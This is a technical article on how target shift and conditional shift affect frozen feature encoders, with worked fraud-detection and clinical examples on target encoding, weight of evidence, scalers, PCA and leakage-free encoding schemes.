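# Target shift and conditional shift in fitted feature encoders

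## Fitted encoders, target shift and conditional shift

A feature encoder is a preprocessing step that turns the raw columns of a data set into numbers that a predictive model can use. A fitted encoder does this using values computed from the training data and then kept, such as an average, a direction in space or a table of rates per category. The model receives only the encoder's output, first for the training data and later for the deployment data, the new cases that need predictions.

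The two sets of data can differ through target shift or conditional shift. The label, Y, is the quantity the model predicts, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, and the features, X, are all the other variables. Under target shift, some values of Y become more or less common. Under conditional shift, the distribution of X changes among cases with the same label. After either shift, the encoder's stored numbers may no longer describe the data passing through it.

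### Fitting and applying

Fitting computes the encoder's numbers from training data, and applying uses those numbers, unchanged, on whatever rows come next. The simplest encoder of this kind is a standard scaler, which puts every feature on a common scale. scikit-learn's *StandardScaler*, part of a widely used Python library, stores the training mean u and the training standard deviation s of each feature and replaces a value x by

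z = (x − u) / s.

If a feature takes the training values 0, 0, 1 and 1, then u and s are both 0.5. The zeros become −1 and the ones become 1. A later value of 2 becomes 3, well outside the training range, and the scaler does not adjust for that.

The standard advice is to keep the scaler as it was fitted on the training data. Sebastian Raschka's *Why do we need to re-use training parameters to transform test data?* explains that the model learned to interpret values on the training scale. If the analyst refits the scaler on the new rows, zero represents the new mean instead of the training mean, and the same measurement can fall on the other side of the model's decision boundary.

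A principal-component projection replaces many features with a few. scikit-learn's *PCA* subtracts each feature's training mean, finds the directions along which the training data vary most, and stores the means and directions. The example in its documentation uses six points in the plane, including (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2), that lie close to a sloping line through the origin. One direction accounts for 99.2% of their variance, so one number is nearly enough to describe each point. That direction weights the two coordinates by about 0.84 and 0.54. *PCA* maps a later point at (2, 2) to about 2.77, whether or not the later points still lie near the original line.

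Scalers and projections look only at X. Target encoding also uses the labels. It deals with columns that hold categories, such as postcodes or merchant names, where a separate yes/no column for each category would run to thousands of columns. Micci-Barreca (2001), in *A preprocessing scheme for high-cardinality categorical attributes in classification and prediction problems*, proposed a single number per category instead: the average label of the training rows in that category, pulled toward the overall average when the category is rare. In the form that Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, give it, the code for a category is

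(sum of the labels in the category + a·p) / (number of rows in the category + a).

Here p is a prior value, usually the average label over the whole training set, and a is a positive constant that controls how strongly the estimate is pulled toward p. With a prior fraud rate of p = 0.05 and a = 10, a merchant with 4 payments, 2 of them fraudulent, gets (2 + 0.5) / 14, or about 0.18, although its raw rate is 0.5. A merchant with 400 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, gets 0.49. A merchant that never appeared in training has no rows to count, so the formula returns p.

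The scikit-learn user guide expresses the same thing as a weighted mix. With n rows in the category, the category's own average gets the weight n/(n + a) and the overall average gets the rest. The choice of a matters a good deal. In a small example with dogs, cats and snakes, scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* gives codes of 80.8, 21 and 43.2 when a is 1. When a is 5,000, the codes are 44.4, 44.1 and 44.3, so the animals are almost indistinguishable. By default, the library sets a to the variance of the labels within the category divided by their overall variance.

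Weight of evidence, an encoding used in credit scoring, replaces a category with the logarithm of the ratio of its frequencies in the two classes, log [P(category | Y=1) / P(category | Y=0)]. Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning*, describe it as almost identical to a version of target encoding on the log-odds scale. They tested seven encoding techniques with five learning algorithms on 24 data sets, and target encoding with some form of smoothing consistently performed best. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection*, compared seven ways of encoding categories on 590,540 records, of which 3.5% were fraudulent.

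### Four kinds of shift

Probability theory offers two ways to take apart the joint distribution of features and labels:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X).

In the product P(Y)P(X|Y), P(Y) is the frequency of each label, and P(X|Y), the class-conditional distribution, is the distribution of features among cases with that label. In the product P(X)P(Y|X), P(X) is the distribution of features across all cases, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the features. A classifier estimates P(Y|X).

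Deployment data without labels cannot be used to predict the new labels meaningfully unless we assume something about how the joint distribution has changed, as Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*. Each named shift is an assumption about which factor of the joint distribution stays the same.

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A lender starts to receive more applications from the self-employed. An applicant with a given record is as likely to default as before. |
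| Target shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Winter comes and more of a clinic's patients have flu. Flu produces the same symptoms as before. |
| Conditional shift | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | The clinic buys a thermometer that reads half a degree high. The share of patients with flu does not move. |
| Generalized target shift | P(Y) and P(X\|Y) | neither | Winter brings more flu, and the new strain causes less fever. |

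The last three rows come from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013). Where P(X|Y) changes, it may change only within certain constraints, for example by moving and rescaling each class's features, because nothing could be recovered from unlabelled data if the change were unrestricted.

A change can fit more than one of the four rows. Suppose the self-employed default more often than the lender's earlier customers. Then the overall default rate rises and the self-employed make up a larger share of defaulters, so both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change. This event is a covariate shift under the second product and a generalized target shift under the first. Real changes can also combine the pure types. Tasche studies "factorizable joint shift", in which the ratio of the deployment density to the training density is a function of the features times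 a function of the label. It reduces to covariate shift if the function of the label is constant, and to target shift if the function of the features is constant. Every factorizable joint shift amounts to a target shift followed by a covariate shift. The definitions also cover numerical labels such as house prices, where target shift means that the distribution of prices changes but the distribution of features among houses at a given price does not.

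The terminology is inconsistent. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the definition of target shift to the 2013 paper, but González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, found the same idea under the names prior probability shift, label shift, prior shift, class-prior change, class-distribution shift, global drift and distribution drift. "Conditional shift" is also ambiguous, since some writers use it for a change in P(Y|X), which others call concept shift.

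The most confusing term is "target" itself. In "target shift" it means the target variable, or label. In much of the literature on moving models from one population to another, the "target distribution" is the distribution of both features and labels in the new population, as opposed to the "source" on which the model was trained. Tasche's paper uses the word both ways within a few pages. The terms "training data" and "deployment data" avoid this ambiguity and leave "target" for the label alone.

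Generalized *target* shift, in the 2013 sense, is easily confused with generalized *label* shift. Generalized label shift, as defined in Tasche's earlier *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), requires that some transformation of the features have the same distribution within each class before and after the shift, though the raw P(X|Y) may change. Generalized target shift does not require such a transformation to exist.

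### Why target shift also changes P(Y|X)

It is tempting to read target shift as a harmless change in proportions that leaves the relation between features and labels alone. It does leave P(X|Y) alone. But the model predicts in the other direction, and Bayes' rule ties that direction to the proportions:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X).

Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of patients without flu do. In the training data, one patient in ten has flu. Out of 100 patients, 8 have flu and a fever and 9 have a fever without flu, so the chance of flu given a fever is 8/17, about 47%. In winter, four patients in ten have flu. Out of 100 patients, 32 then have flu and a fever and 6 have a fever without flu, so the chance is 32/38, about 84%. Flu causes fever as often as before, but the correct estimate of a feverish patient's chance of having flu has nearly doubled.

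The general formula needs only the prior ratio of each label, w(y), which is the label's share in the deployment data divided by its share in the training data. Write P for training probabilities and Q for deployment probabilities. Bayes' rule gives Q(y|x) = Q(y) · P(x|y) / Q(x), because P(x|y) has not moved. Applying the rule again, to the training data, turns P(x|y) into P(y|x) · P(x) / P(y). The factor P(x)/Q(x) is the same for every label, so it disappears once the probabilities are scaled to sum to one:

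Q(y|x) = w(y) · P(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) · P(k|x),

where the sum runs over all labels k. In the flu example w is 4 for flu and 2/3 for the rest, and the odds of flu rise sixfold for every patient, feverish or not. With two labels the only predictions that survive a target shift are those already at 0 or 1, where the features settle the label completely. (Finding w when nobody has labelled the deployment data is a separate estimation problem.)

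Target encoding replaces each category with a smoothed estimate of P(Y=1 | category), and target shift changes that probability.

### Which way the causes run

When the same shift can be described in two ways, Zhang and colleagues choose between the descriptions by considering whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, P(Y) describes how the cause comes about and P(X|Y) describes how it produces its effects. These two need not change together. Infections rise in winter for reasons that have nothing to do with how a virus raises body temperature, so it is plausible to assume that P(X|Y) stays stable while P(Y) changes. P(Y|X) depends on both, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stay stable. Where the features cause the label, as income and debts affect whether a borrower defaults, the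 same reasoning favours covariate shift.

Each of the three 2013 cases corresponds to a diagram with three nodes: the label Y, the features X, and the "domain", which records whether a data point belongs to the training or the deployment data. An arrow runs from Y to X in all three diagrams.

- Target shift has one more arrow, from the domain to Y. The domain affects the features only by way of the label, so among cases with the same label the features have the same distribution in both sets of data.
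- For conditional shift, the extra arrow runs from the domain to X. Labels are equally common in both sets, but the way a label produces features depends on where the case comes from.
- Generalized target shift has both of these arrows.

Each missing arrow in the graph is an assumption that comes from background knowledge about the problem. An arrow from Y to X does not rule out another from the domain to X. If a clinic begins to test people with mild complaints, both the share of flu among those tested and the typical symptoms of its flu cases will change, though the virus is the same. Coarse labels cause a similar problem. If Y is only "ill" or "well", and "ill" covers both flu and colds, then a change in the mix of the two alters P(X|Y) even when the symptoms of each disease stay the same. The causal direction is even less clear in fraud, where a thief's intention shapes the payment but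 the kind of shop may also shape the thief's opportunity, so the arrows plausibly run both ways.

### What to do with the stored numbers

When deployment data drift after an encoder and a model have been fitted, the user must decide whether to update the encoder's stored numbers. For example, a rise in average temperature at a clinic could come from a faulty thermometer or from an outbreak. Subtracting the new average corrects the thermometer's error, but if there is an outbreak, it removes part of the signal.

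The most conservative option is to freeze the encoder and, if the class proportions have changed, correct the model's output. Re-estimation recomputes the encoder's statistics on the new data. It uses only the inputs, so it can update a scaler or a projection but not a target encoding, whose table consists of average labels. A more ambitious option is to align the features class by class, so that flu cases in the deployment data match flu cases in the training data. Zhang and colleagues do this without deployment labels, by reweighting or transforming the training data until its features match the distribution of the new ones. The last option is to refit the encoder on newly labelled data, which means waiting for someone to collect the labels.

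## What each shift does to a frozen encoder

An encoder stays frozen unless somebody updates it. In a simple example, a bank sorts its merchants into two categories, A and B, and 10% of the payments in its training data are fraudulent. Category A holds 60% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the legitimate ones, and B holds the rest. Out of 1,000 payments, A has 60 fraudulent and 180 legitimate ones. Target encoding without smoothing gives A the code 60/240 = 0.25 and B the code 40/760 = 0.053.

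The data can then shift in one of two ways. Under the target shift, fraud rises to 30% of payments, but fraudsters and honest customers use the same merchants as before. Under the conditional shift, fraud stays at 10% of payments but moves away from A, which then has only 20% of the frauds and 30% of the legitimate payments.

| Per 1,000 payments | Frauds in A | Legitimate in A | True rate in A | Frauds in B | Legitimate in B | True rate in B |
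|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60 | 180 | 0.25 | 40 | 720 | 0.053 |
| Target shift | 180 | 140 | 0.5625 | 120 | 560 | 0.176 |
| Conditional shift | 20 | 270 | 0.069 | 80 | 630 | 0.113 |

The frozen encoder gives A 0.25 and B 0.053 in all three rows.

### Target shift adds one constant to all log-odds

After the target shift both codes are too low, by 0.31 for A and by 0.12 for B, so adding a single number to the codes would not correct them. It does work on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), with the natural logarithm. For a category c and an overall fraud rate π, Bayes' rule gives

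P(Y=1|c) / P(Y=0|c) = [P(c|Y=1) / P(c|Y=0)] · [π / (1 − π)],

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

logit P(Y=1|c) = log [P(c|Y=1) / P(c|Y=0)] + logit π.

The first term on the right depends only on how each class spreads over the categories, which target shift leaves alone. The second term is the same for every category. So when the fraud rate changes, the log-odds of every category move by

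logit(new π) − logit(old π).

Here that is −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. A goes from −1.10 to 0.25 and B from −2.89 to −1.54. These new values convert to the probabilities in the table, 0.5625 and 0.176. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply the same correction to medical risk scores by multiplying odds. For A, the rise from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds of 1/3 by 27/7, giving 9/7. They point out that developers often train such scores on more balanced classes than a clinic will see, so a known target shift is present from the first day of use.

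Adding the same constant to two numbers doesn't change which is larger, so A is still riskier than B. The old codes still rank the categories correctly, but they are wrong as probabilities.

### Which models suffer

The shift directly affects decisions made with a fixed threshold. Suppose the bank reads the code as the probability of fraud and blocks a payment when it exceeds 0.5. Payments in A have a code of 0.25, so they pass, though most of them are now fraudulent. A cut-off of 0.5 is still right for accurate probabilities, because the best cut-off then depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error, as Flores and colleagues explain. But a true probability of 0.5 now corresponds to a frozen code of about 0.21. If the bank knows only that the fraud rate is between 10% and 30%, the right cut-off on the frozen scale could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.5, and the codes need to be accurate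 over that whole range.

The shift affects linear models to different degrees. A model that predicts the probability as a straight-line function of the code would need a new slope and a new intercept. On these numbers, it would have to predict 0.07 + 1.96 × code instead of the code alone. Logistic regression works in log-odds, so if the model was correct before the shift, the bank can repair it completely by estimating the new fraud rate and adding 1.35 to the intercept. Until then, the model's probabilities, like the codes, still reflect the old fraud rate.

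A decision tree uses the code only to split the data, for example at "code above 0.15", and that split separates A from B as well after the shift as before it. The derivation above applies to each leaf as it does to a category, so the fraud rates stored in the leaves are out of date by the same 1.35, but the splits remain valid and the ranking of the leaves stays the same.

### Smoothing and extra classes

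The log-odds rule is exact for the true rates but only approximate for smoothed codes, because smoothing changes the codes of small categories more than those of large ones. For example, if category C has 10 training payments, 5 of them fraudulent, and the smoothing constant a is 10, C's code is (5 + 1)/20 = 0.30. This ranks C above A, which has so many rows that smoothing barely affects it. At a fraud rate of 30%, the log-odds rule puts C's own rate at 0.79. A refitted encoder would give C a code of (7.9 + 3)/20, or about 0.55, just below A's, but the frozen table keeps the old order. Adding 1.35 to the log-odds of C's old code doesn't reproduce the new code either, since it turns 0.30 into 0.62.

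Other smoothing formulas behave similarly. The *Target Encoder* in scikit-learn-contrib, for instance, weights a category's own average by an S-shaped function of its row count, and the user chooses the count at which the weight reaches one half.

With more than two labels, scikit-learn's target encoder produces one column per label, each holding the probability of that label in the category. Target shift can then change the order of the categories even by their true rates for a label, because the general correction for new label proportions divides by a sum over all the labels, and that sum differs between categories.

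Suppose the bank distinguishes legitimate payments, stolen cards and refund abuse. One merchant category has them in the proportions 60, 20 and 20, and another in the proportions 80, 15 and 5, so stolen cards are more common in the first. Then refund abuse becomes seven times as common relative to the other two labels. The proportions become 60, 20 and 140 in the first category and 80, 15 and 35 in the second. Stolen cards now make up 9% of the first and 12% of the second, although nothing about their use has changed. The log-odds between any two labels still move by the same constant in every category, so the rule still holds for pairs of labels, but a column of probabilities for one label against all the rest may rank the categories differently after the shift.

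### Weight of evidence does not move

The first term in the derivation, log [P(c|Y=1) / P(c|Y=0)], is the weight of evidence. It is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for A and log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 for B. Target shift does not change either class-conditional distribution, so these values remain correct when the fraud rate rises from 10% to 30%.

The rearranged equation gives the same result from another side. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, define the quantity as the log-odds after seeing the evidence minus the log-odds before. For A that is −1.10 − (−2.20) in the training data and 0.25 − (−0.85) after the shift. Both terms rise by 1.35, and the difference stays at 1.10. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use this identity for a borrower's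 whole credit record, so the cancellation is not peculiar to single columns. (Credit scorers often put the good borrowers on top of the fraction, which only flips the sign.)

A model that uses weight of evidence still has to change. The usual credit scorecard is a logistic regression that multiplies each weight of evidence by a coefficient and adds an intercept. With merchant category as the only feature, the coefficient is 1 and the intercept is logit(0.10) = −2.20. The target shift makes only the intercept wrong. This is tidier than target encoding, where the stale fraud rate affects every entry in the table.

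One of two practical limits on the invariance is sampling error, which a frozen table preserves. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) estimates the variance of a category's weight of evidence as one over its number of good cases plus one over its number of bad ones. With 60 frauds and 180 legitimate payments, A's value of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.15. A category with two of each has a standard error of 1, about as large as A's value.

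The other is smoothing. *Evaluating categorical encoding methods on a real credit card fraud detection database* (De la Bourdonnaye and Daniel, 2021) adds a small constant to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the constant is 1, A's value moves from 1.092 to 1.093 under the target shift, which hardly matters, though very small categories move more.

The same authors compared the two encodings on ten million card transactions from a French bank. Without smoothing, weight of evidence is an increasing function of the target code, so a tree could make identical splits on either. Their results are roughly consistent with this. Compared with no encoding, target encoding improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 9% in the boosted-tree library LightGBM and by 6% in XGBoost, while weight of evidence improved it by 8% and 1%. The rankings changed with the random seed,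 so chance as well as smoothing may have contributed to the XGBoost gap. Four years later, Sudjianto and Burakov got areas under the ROC curve between 0.82 and 0.84 on credit data, whether they used weight of evidence with logistic regression, a separate column per category, or constrained boosted trees. Neither comparison included a deliberate target shift, so the argument for weight of evidence under target shift relies on the algebra.

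### Conditional shift can reverse the order

In the last row of the table, the true rates are 0.069 in A and 0.113 in B. B is now the riskier category, but the frozen target codes still rate A as much riskier. The correct weight of evidence is now log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 for A and log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13 for B, so the frozen values of 1.10 and −0.69 both have the wrong sign. To repair the predictions, the bank would have to lower A's log-odds by 1.50 and raise B's by 0.83, which a new intercept can't do because it shifts both by the same amount.

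Suppose the bank reviews every payment in A by hand. On the training data, this catches 60% of frauds by checking 24% of payments. After the target shift, it still catches 60% of frauds, but staff have to check 32% of payments. After the conditional shift, they check 29% of payments and catch 20% of frauds, which is worse than picking payments at random.

Routine checks can miss the conditional shift's reversal of the ranking. The average frozen code after that shift is 0.11, close to the true fraud rate of 0.10. After the target shift it is 0.12 when the true rate is 0.30, a gap that anyone who later receives some labels will notice. Lenders also monitor the distribution of inputs over categories with the population stability index, which sums (new share − old share) · log(new share / old share). The index is 0.032 for the target shift and 0.013 for the conditional shift. By the thresholds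 in Sudjianto and Burakov's 2025 framework, a value below 0.02 indicates a stable population and one between 0.02 and 0.10 moderate drift, so the index would flag the target shift, which preserves the ranking, but not the conditional shift.

Trees are vulnerable too. The split still separates A from B, but it sends A's payments to the leaf with the high fraud rate. A flexible model may even lose more accuracy than a simple one, because it has learned finer details that can go out of date. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives an example from a major British bank's personal loans between 1993 and 1997. Hand trained a tree and a linear classifier on 2,500 early customers and applied both, unchanged, to later ones. The tree was more accurate at first, but its advantage was shrinking by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank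 would have had all the labels it needed to build the models only at roughly that point. Hand did not separate changes in P(Y) from changes in P(X|Y), so the example shows that frozen models deteriorate but not which shift was responsible.

### A lemma for every fixed encoder

The invariance of weight of evidence under target shift comes from a property that all frozen encoders share.

**Lemma.** Let e be a fixed function of the features. If P(X|Y) is the same in the training and deployment data, then so is the distribution of the encoded features e(X) given Y.

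**Proof.** Take any set S of encoded values, and let R be the set of raw feature values that e maps into S. Write P for training and Q for deployment probabilities. For every label y,

Q(e(X) ∈ S | Y=y) = Q(X ∈ R | Y=y) = P(X ∈ R | Y=y) = P(e(X) ∈ S | Y=y).

The middle step is the assumption, and the other two follow from the definition of R.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove this for the case where e is a classifier and e(X) is its prediction. How e was chosen doesn't matter. A target encoder uses labels during fitting, but once its table is fixed, it is a function of the features. The same is true of a pipeline of a scaler, a projection and a model. The function must be the same for both data sets, and target encoding can break this condition if training rows get codes computed from their own labels.

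Covariate shift, by contrast, may not survive when an encoder drops features or maps them to fewer values, as Tasche (2022) shows in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*. Suppose half of A's payments come from electronics shops, where 40% are fraudulent, and half from travel agents, where 10% are. Then electronics grows to four fifths of A's payments. The fraud rate at each kind of shop stays the same, so this is a pure covariate shift in the raw features. But the rate in A rises from 0.25 to 0.34, so the frozen code is wrong. Tasche proves that, as long as the new data stay within the range of the old, covariate shift is guaranteed to survive encoding only if the encoded features keep all the information about the label that was in the raw ones.

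Even when the lemma holds, the overall distribution of the encoded data can change. Under target shift, the share of payments with the code 0.25 rises from 24% to 32%, because frauds are more common and A is more common among frauds than among other payments. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that no transformation of the features can make the joint distribution of encoded features and labels the same in both data sets, because that distribution includes the labels, whose proportions differ.

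### A scaler under each shift

Suppose each payment also comes with a reading from a sensor in the payment terminal. Readings are normally distributed in each class, with a mean of 50 for legitimate payments, a mean of 70 for frauds and a standard deviation of 10 in both. At a fraud rate of 10%, the scaler stores the overall mean of 52 and the overall standard deviation of 11.7. It maps a typical legitimate payment to −0.17 and a typical fraud to 1.54.

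When fraud rises to 30%, the overall mean of the raw readings rises to 56, so the scaled data no longer average zero. This is harmless because a typical legitimate payment is still at −0.17 and a typical fraud at 1.54, consistent with the lemma. The model needs only the correction for the new fraud rate.

If the fraud rate stays at 10% but a software update changes every reading from x to 1.2x + 3, the shift is conditional. The frozen scaler still subtracts 52 and divides by 11.7, so a typical legitimate payment moves to 0.94 and a typical fraud to 3.00. If the model flags readings above 60, it flagged 16% of legitimate payments before the update and flags 60% after it, and a tree that splits at 60 makes the same mistakes.

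The sensor change is milder than the merchant example in that recomputing the scaler on the new inputs would correct the encoding. This works because higher readings still indicate more fraud and every old reading can be recovered from the new one.

### What the encoder has already discarded

The lemma guarantees that the encoded features keep the same relation to the label, however weak, so it holds even for an encoder that maps every payment to zero. An encoder fitted when a class was rare may retain little information about that class. If the class later becomes common, correcting for the class proportions cannot recover the lost information.

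Principal-component projections do this in a way that depends directly on the class proportions. Take two uncorrelated features. Frauds and legitimate payments differ by 3 on the first, which has a variance of 1 within each class. The second has a variance of 2 and no connection with fraud. Over all payments, the variance of the first feature is

1 + π(1 − π) · 3²,

where π is the fraud rate. At 10% this is 1.81, so a projection that keeps one component keeps the second feature and drops the one that identifies fraud. At 30% it would have been 2.89, and the projection would have kept the right one. *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) derives the general form of this variance and concludes that the method works poorly when classes are imbalanced. After fraud rises to 30%, the encoded frauds in this example are distributed exactly as before, which is also exactly how the legitimate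 payments are distributed.

Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, proves that a projection can keep more than 99.9999% of the variance and lose all information about a rare class. The best possible classifier on the encoded data then gives every row the same answer. The theorem assumes that the label depends only on the discarded components and that all components are independent, which Tembine describes as the worst case. One proposed remedy, which has to be applied before the encoder is frozen, is to give the rare class more weight when computing the means and covariances. In the two-feature example, giving each fraud a weight of 27/7, or about 3.9, reproduces the covariance that the data would have at a fraud rate of 30%, and the projection keeps the useful feature.

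Biologists run into a less extreme version when they look for rare cell types. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DR-GEM enables self-supervised machine learning for single-cell embeddings and annotations*, show that if only one type of cell, with share w, expresses a pair of genes, the covariance of the two genes across all cells is

w · (covariance within that type) + w(1 − w) · (product of their mean levels in that type).

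Both terms shrink towards zero as the type becomes rarer. In a simulation with 21,550 cells, 50 of them of the rarest type, the projection reproduced the rare cells worst, and clustering then assigned them to other types. In eight real data sets, rare cells were among the worst-reproduced tenth 1.15 to 9.18 times as often as expected from their share of the data. A badly reproduced cell may still be recognisable, so these ratios measure the risk of losing the class, not actual loss. Scaling the genes before projecting does not necessarily help. In a simulation in *Model-based dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA-seq using generalized bilinear models*, two informative genes were mixed with 998 that carried only noise. A projection of the log-transformed data onto two components separated the two common cell types but not the two rare ones. With scaling, it separated none of the four.

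It is possible to put an exact price on what an encoder discards. Log loss charges a prediction minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, proves that encoding raises the lowest achievable log loss by

I(Y; X | e(X)),

the information about the label that the raw features contain beyond what the encoded ones do. No later model can win it back. Sevetlidis studies a change of loss function on unchanged data, but the identity holds for any one distribution, so it applies before a shift and after it.

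Suppose the bank's encoder had merged A and B. Encoders commonly merge values in columns such as the merchant category code, which has hundreds of values, many of them rare. On the training data, the merger raises log loss by 0.033 per payment. At a fraud rate of 30%, it raises log loss by 0.075, more than twice as much, even though the merchants' customers behave as they did before. An analyst who judged the merger acceptable on the training data would have underestimated the later increase.

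Target encoding also merges categories that have the same training rate, because it gives them the same code. With two labels, target shift does no harm here, because both true rates change together. Under conditional shift the rates may diverge, and a model that receives only the code can't tell the categories apart. But discarding information can also help. For example, an encoder that drops the sensor reading is unaffected by the software update.

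The last case is a category that never appeared in the training sample. Suppose one merchant category accounts for 1% of frauds and no legitimate payments. A training sample with 100 frauds has a 37% chance of containing none from that category. If the bank later processes 10,000 payments at a fraud rate of 30%, about 30 of them will come from that category. All of these will be fraudulent, but the encoder will assign each the old average of 0.10. A label that never occurred in training is worse still, because calculating its prior ratio would require dividing by zero. Lipton and colleagues rule that case out by assuming that the training data include every class.

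## Encoding each training row without its own label

Even when the data distribution hasn't changed, target encoding often breaks the lemma's condition that training rows and new rows are encoded by the same function. This happens because a training row's label helps determine its own category's code, while a new row's label is unknown and can't contribute to any code. On this view, part of the mismatch between training and deployment data arises during training, and the remedy is to compute each training row's code from other rows.

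### A row's own label in its code

Prokhorenkova and colleagues developed this argument for CatBoost, a library for gradient boosting, which builds a model out of many small decision trees. They start with an extreme case. Suppose a column holds a different value in every row, as a payment's reference number does, and each label is 1 with probability one half whatever the value. The column is useless for prediction. With a smoothing constant a = 1 and a prior p = 0.5, target encoding gives a training row with label y the code

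(y + 0.5) / 2,

which is 0.75 if the label is 1 and 0.25 if it is 0. A tree that splits at 0.5 then classifies every training row correctly. A new row has a reference number that is not in the table, so its code is the prior, 0.5. All new rows fall on the same side of the split and get the same prediction, which is right half the time. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

The CatBoost paper calls this a conditional shift and cites the 2013 paper by Zhang and colleagues for the term. The name fits the encoded data because P(Y) is the same in both sets, but rows with label 1 always have the code 0.75 in training and 0.5 afterwards. Unlike with a faulty thermometer or a software update in a payment terminal, the raw features have not shifted.

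Larger categories dilute the effect. Take a category with n training rows, each of which has label 1 with probability q, independently of the others. In-sample encoding averages all n labels, including the row's own. If the row's own label is 1, its expected code is

(1 + (n − 1)q + a·p) / (n + a),

and if its label is 0, the leading 1 disappears. So the expected codes of the two classes differ by 1/(n + a) among training rows, even in a column that has nothing to do with the label. Among new rows in the category they do not differ. With a = 10, this spurious gap is 0.07 for a merchant with 4 payments and 0.002 for a merchant with 400. Weight of evidence has the same weakness, because its counts per class also come from the labels.

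scikit-learn's *Target Encoder's Internal Cross fitting* demonstrates the damage on 50,000 synthetic rows with a numerical label and three categorical columns. One column is informative and has 100 categories, another is a random reshuffling of it, and the third gives each row one of 45,000 random identifiers. A linear model trained on in-sample codes explains 86% of the label's variance in the training data and only 63% in the test data, because it puts too much weight on the two useless columns. When the library encodes each training row from other rows instead, the figures are 80% and 79%.

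### Ways to leave the label out

Prokhorenkova and colleagues ask for two properties. The expected code given the label should be the same for a training row as for a new row, and all the training data should be used both to compute the codes and to train the model. In-sample encoding lacks the first property.

Holdout encoding secures them by splitting the training data in two. The analyst computes the table from one part and trains the model on the other. The table is then a fixed function that does not depend on the labels used to train the model, so the lemma applies in full. But each row contributes to either the table or the model, which makes both less precise.

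Leave-one-out encoding is meant to avoid that waste. It computes a training row's code from all the other rows in the category, and a new row's code from all the training rows. It fails badly on a column that has the same value in every row. Suppose there are 1,000 training payments, 100 of them fraudulent, with a = 10 and p = 0.1. For a fraudulent payment, the other 999 rows contain 99 frauds, so the code is (99 + 1)/1,009 = 0.0991. For a legitimate payment, the other 999 rows contain all 100 frauds, so the code is (100 + 1)/1,009 = 0.1001. A split at 0.0996 separates the two classes perfectly, though the column carries no information. New payments all get 101/1,010 = 0.1, which is on the legitimate side of the split, so the model misses every fraud.

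A model can infer the labels by comparing rows, because all the rows share the same total, and subtracting a label of 1 from it leaves a smaller number than subtracting a 0. This leak is easy to overlook because any one row's code, averaged over possible training sets, does not depend on that row's own label.

K-fold cross-fitting removes whole groups of rows at a time. The procedure is:

1. Divide the training rows at random into k folds, usually five.
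2. For each fold, compute a table from the other k − 1 folds and use it to encode the rows in that fold.
3. Train the model on these codes.
4. Compute one more table from all the training rows, and use it for new data.

A category with a single row now gets the prior in training. Two payments in the same fold and category always have the same code, so the code can't distinguish a fraud from a legitimate payment there. A weaker form of the leave-one-out problem remains between folds. In the constant column, a fold with 25 of the 100 frauds gets the code 76/810 = 0.094, and a fold with 15 gets 86/810 = 0.106. A split between these codes separates groups with fraud rates of 12.5% and 7.5%, which is misleading but far from perfect separation. Putting 20 frauds in each fold would remove the difference.

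In scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder*, *fit_transform* cross-fits the training rows. Calling *fit* and then *transform* on those rows produces in-sample codes instead. This mistake is easy to make because both approaches give the same result for a standard scaler.

CatBoost's solution, ordered statistics, puts the training rows in a random order and computes each row's code only from earlier rows in the same category. Suppose five payments at one merchant have the labels 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 in that order, with a = 1 and p = 0.1. Their codes are 0.10, 0.55, 0.37, 0.28 and 0.42. A new payment's code uses all five labels and is 0.35.

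The early codes are noisy because they rest on few rows. CatBoost therefore draws several random orders and switches between them from tree to tree. In its developers' tests, using three orders instead of one reduced log loss by 0.19% on average, and using nine reduced it by 0.38%. Smoothing also pulls an early row's code closer to the prior than a new row's, so the expected codes for training rows and new rows are only approximately equal. The appendix of the CatBoost paper guarantees exact equality for a variant that computes every code, in training and afterwards, from the same fixed number of preceding rows. K-fold codes have a milder form of this mismatch, since with five folds each training code is computed from about 80% of the rows used for the final table.

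A simple automatic test for own-label leaks changes the label of one training row and requires that row's features to stay the same. *TabDAG* (Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to feature-building programs written by a language model, and the test caught leaks under every method compared. It also rejects a k-fold encoder whose prior p is the average over all rows, because the row's label still enters through p. One encoder shown in the paper avoids this by computing p from the other folds too. Leave-one-out encoding would pass, however, so a pass does not prove that an encoding is safe.

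### How much the choice matters

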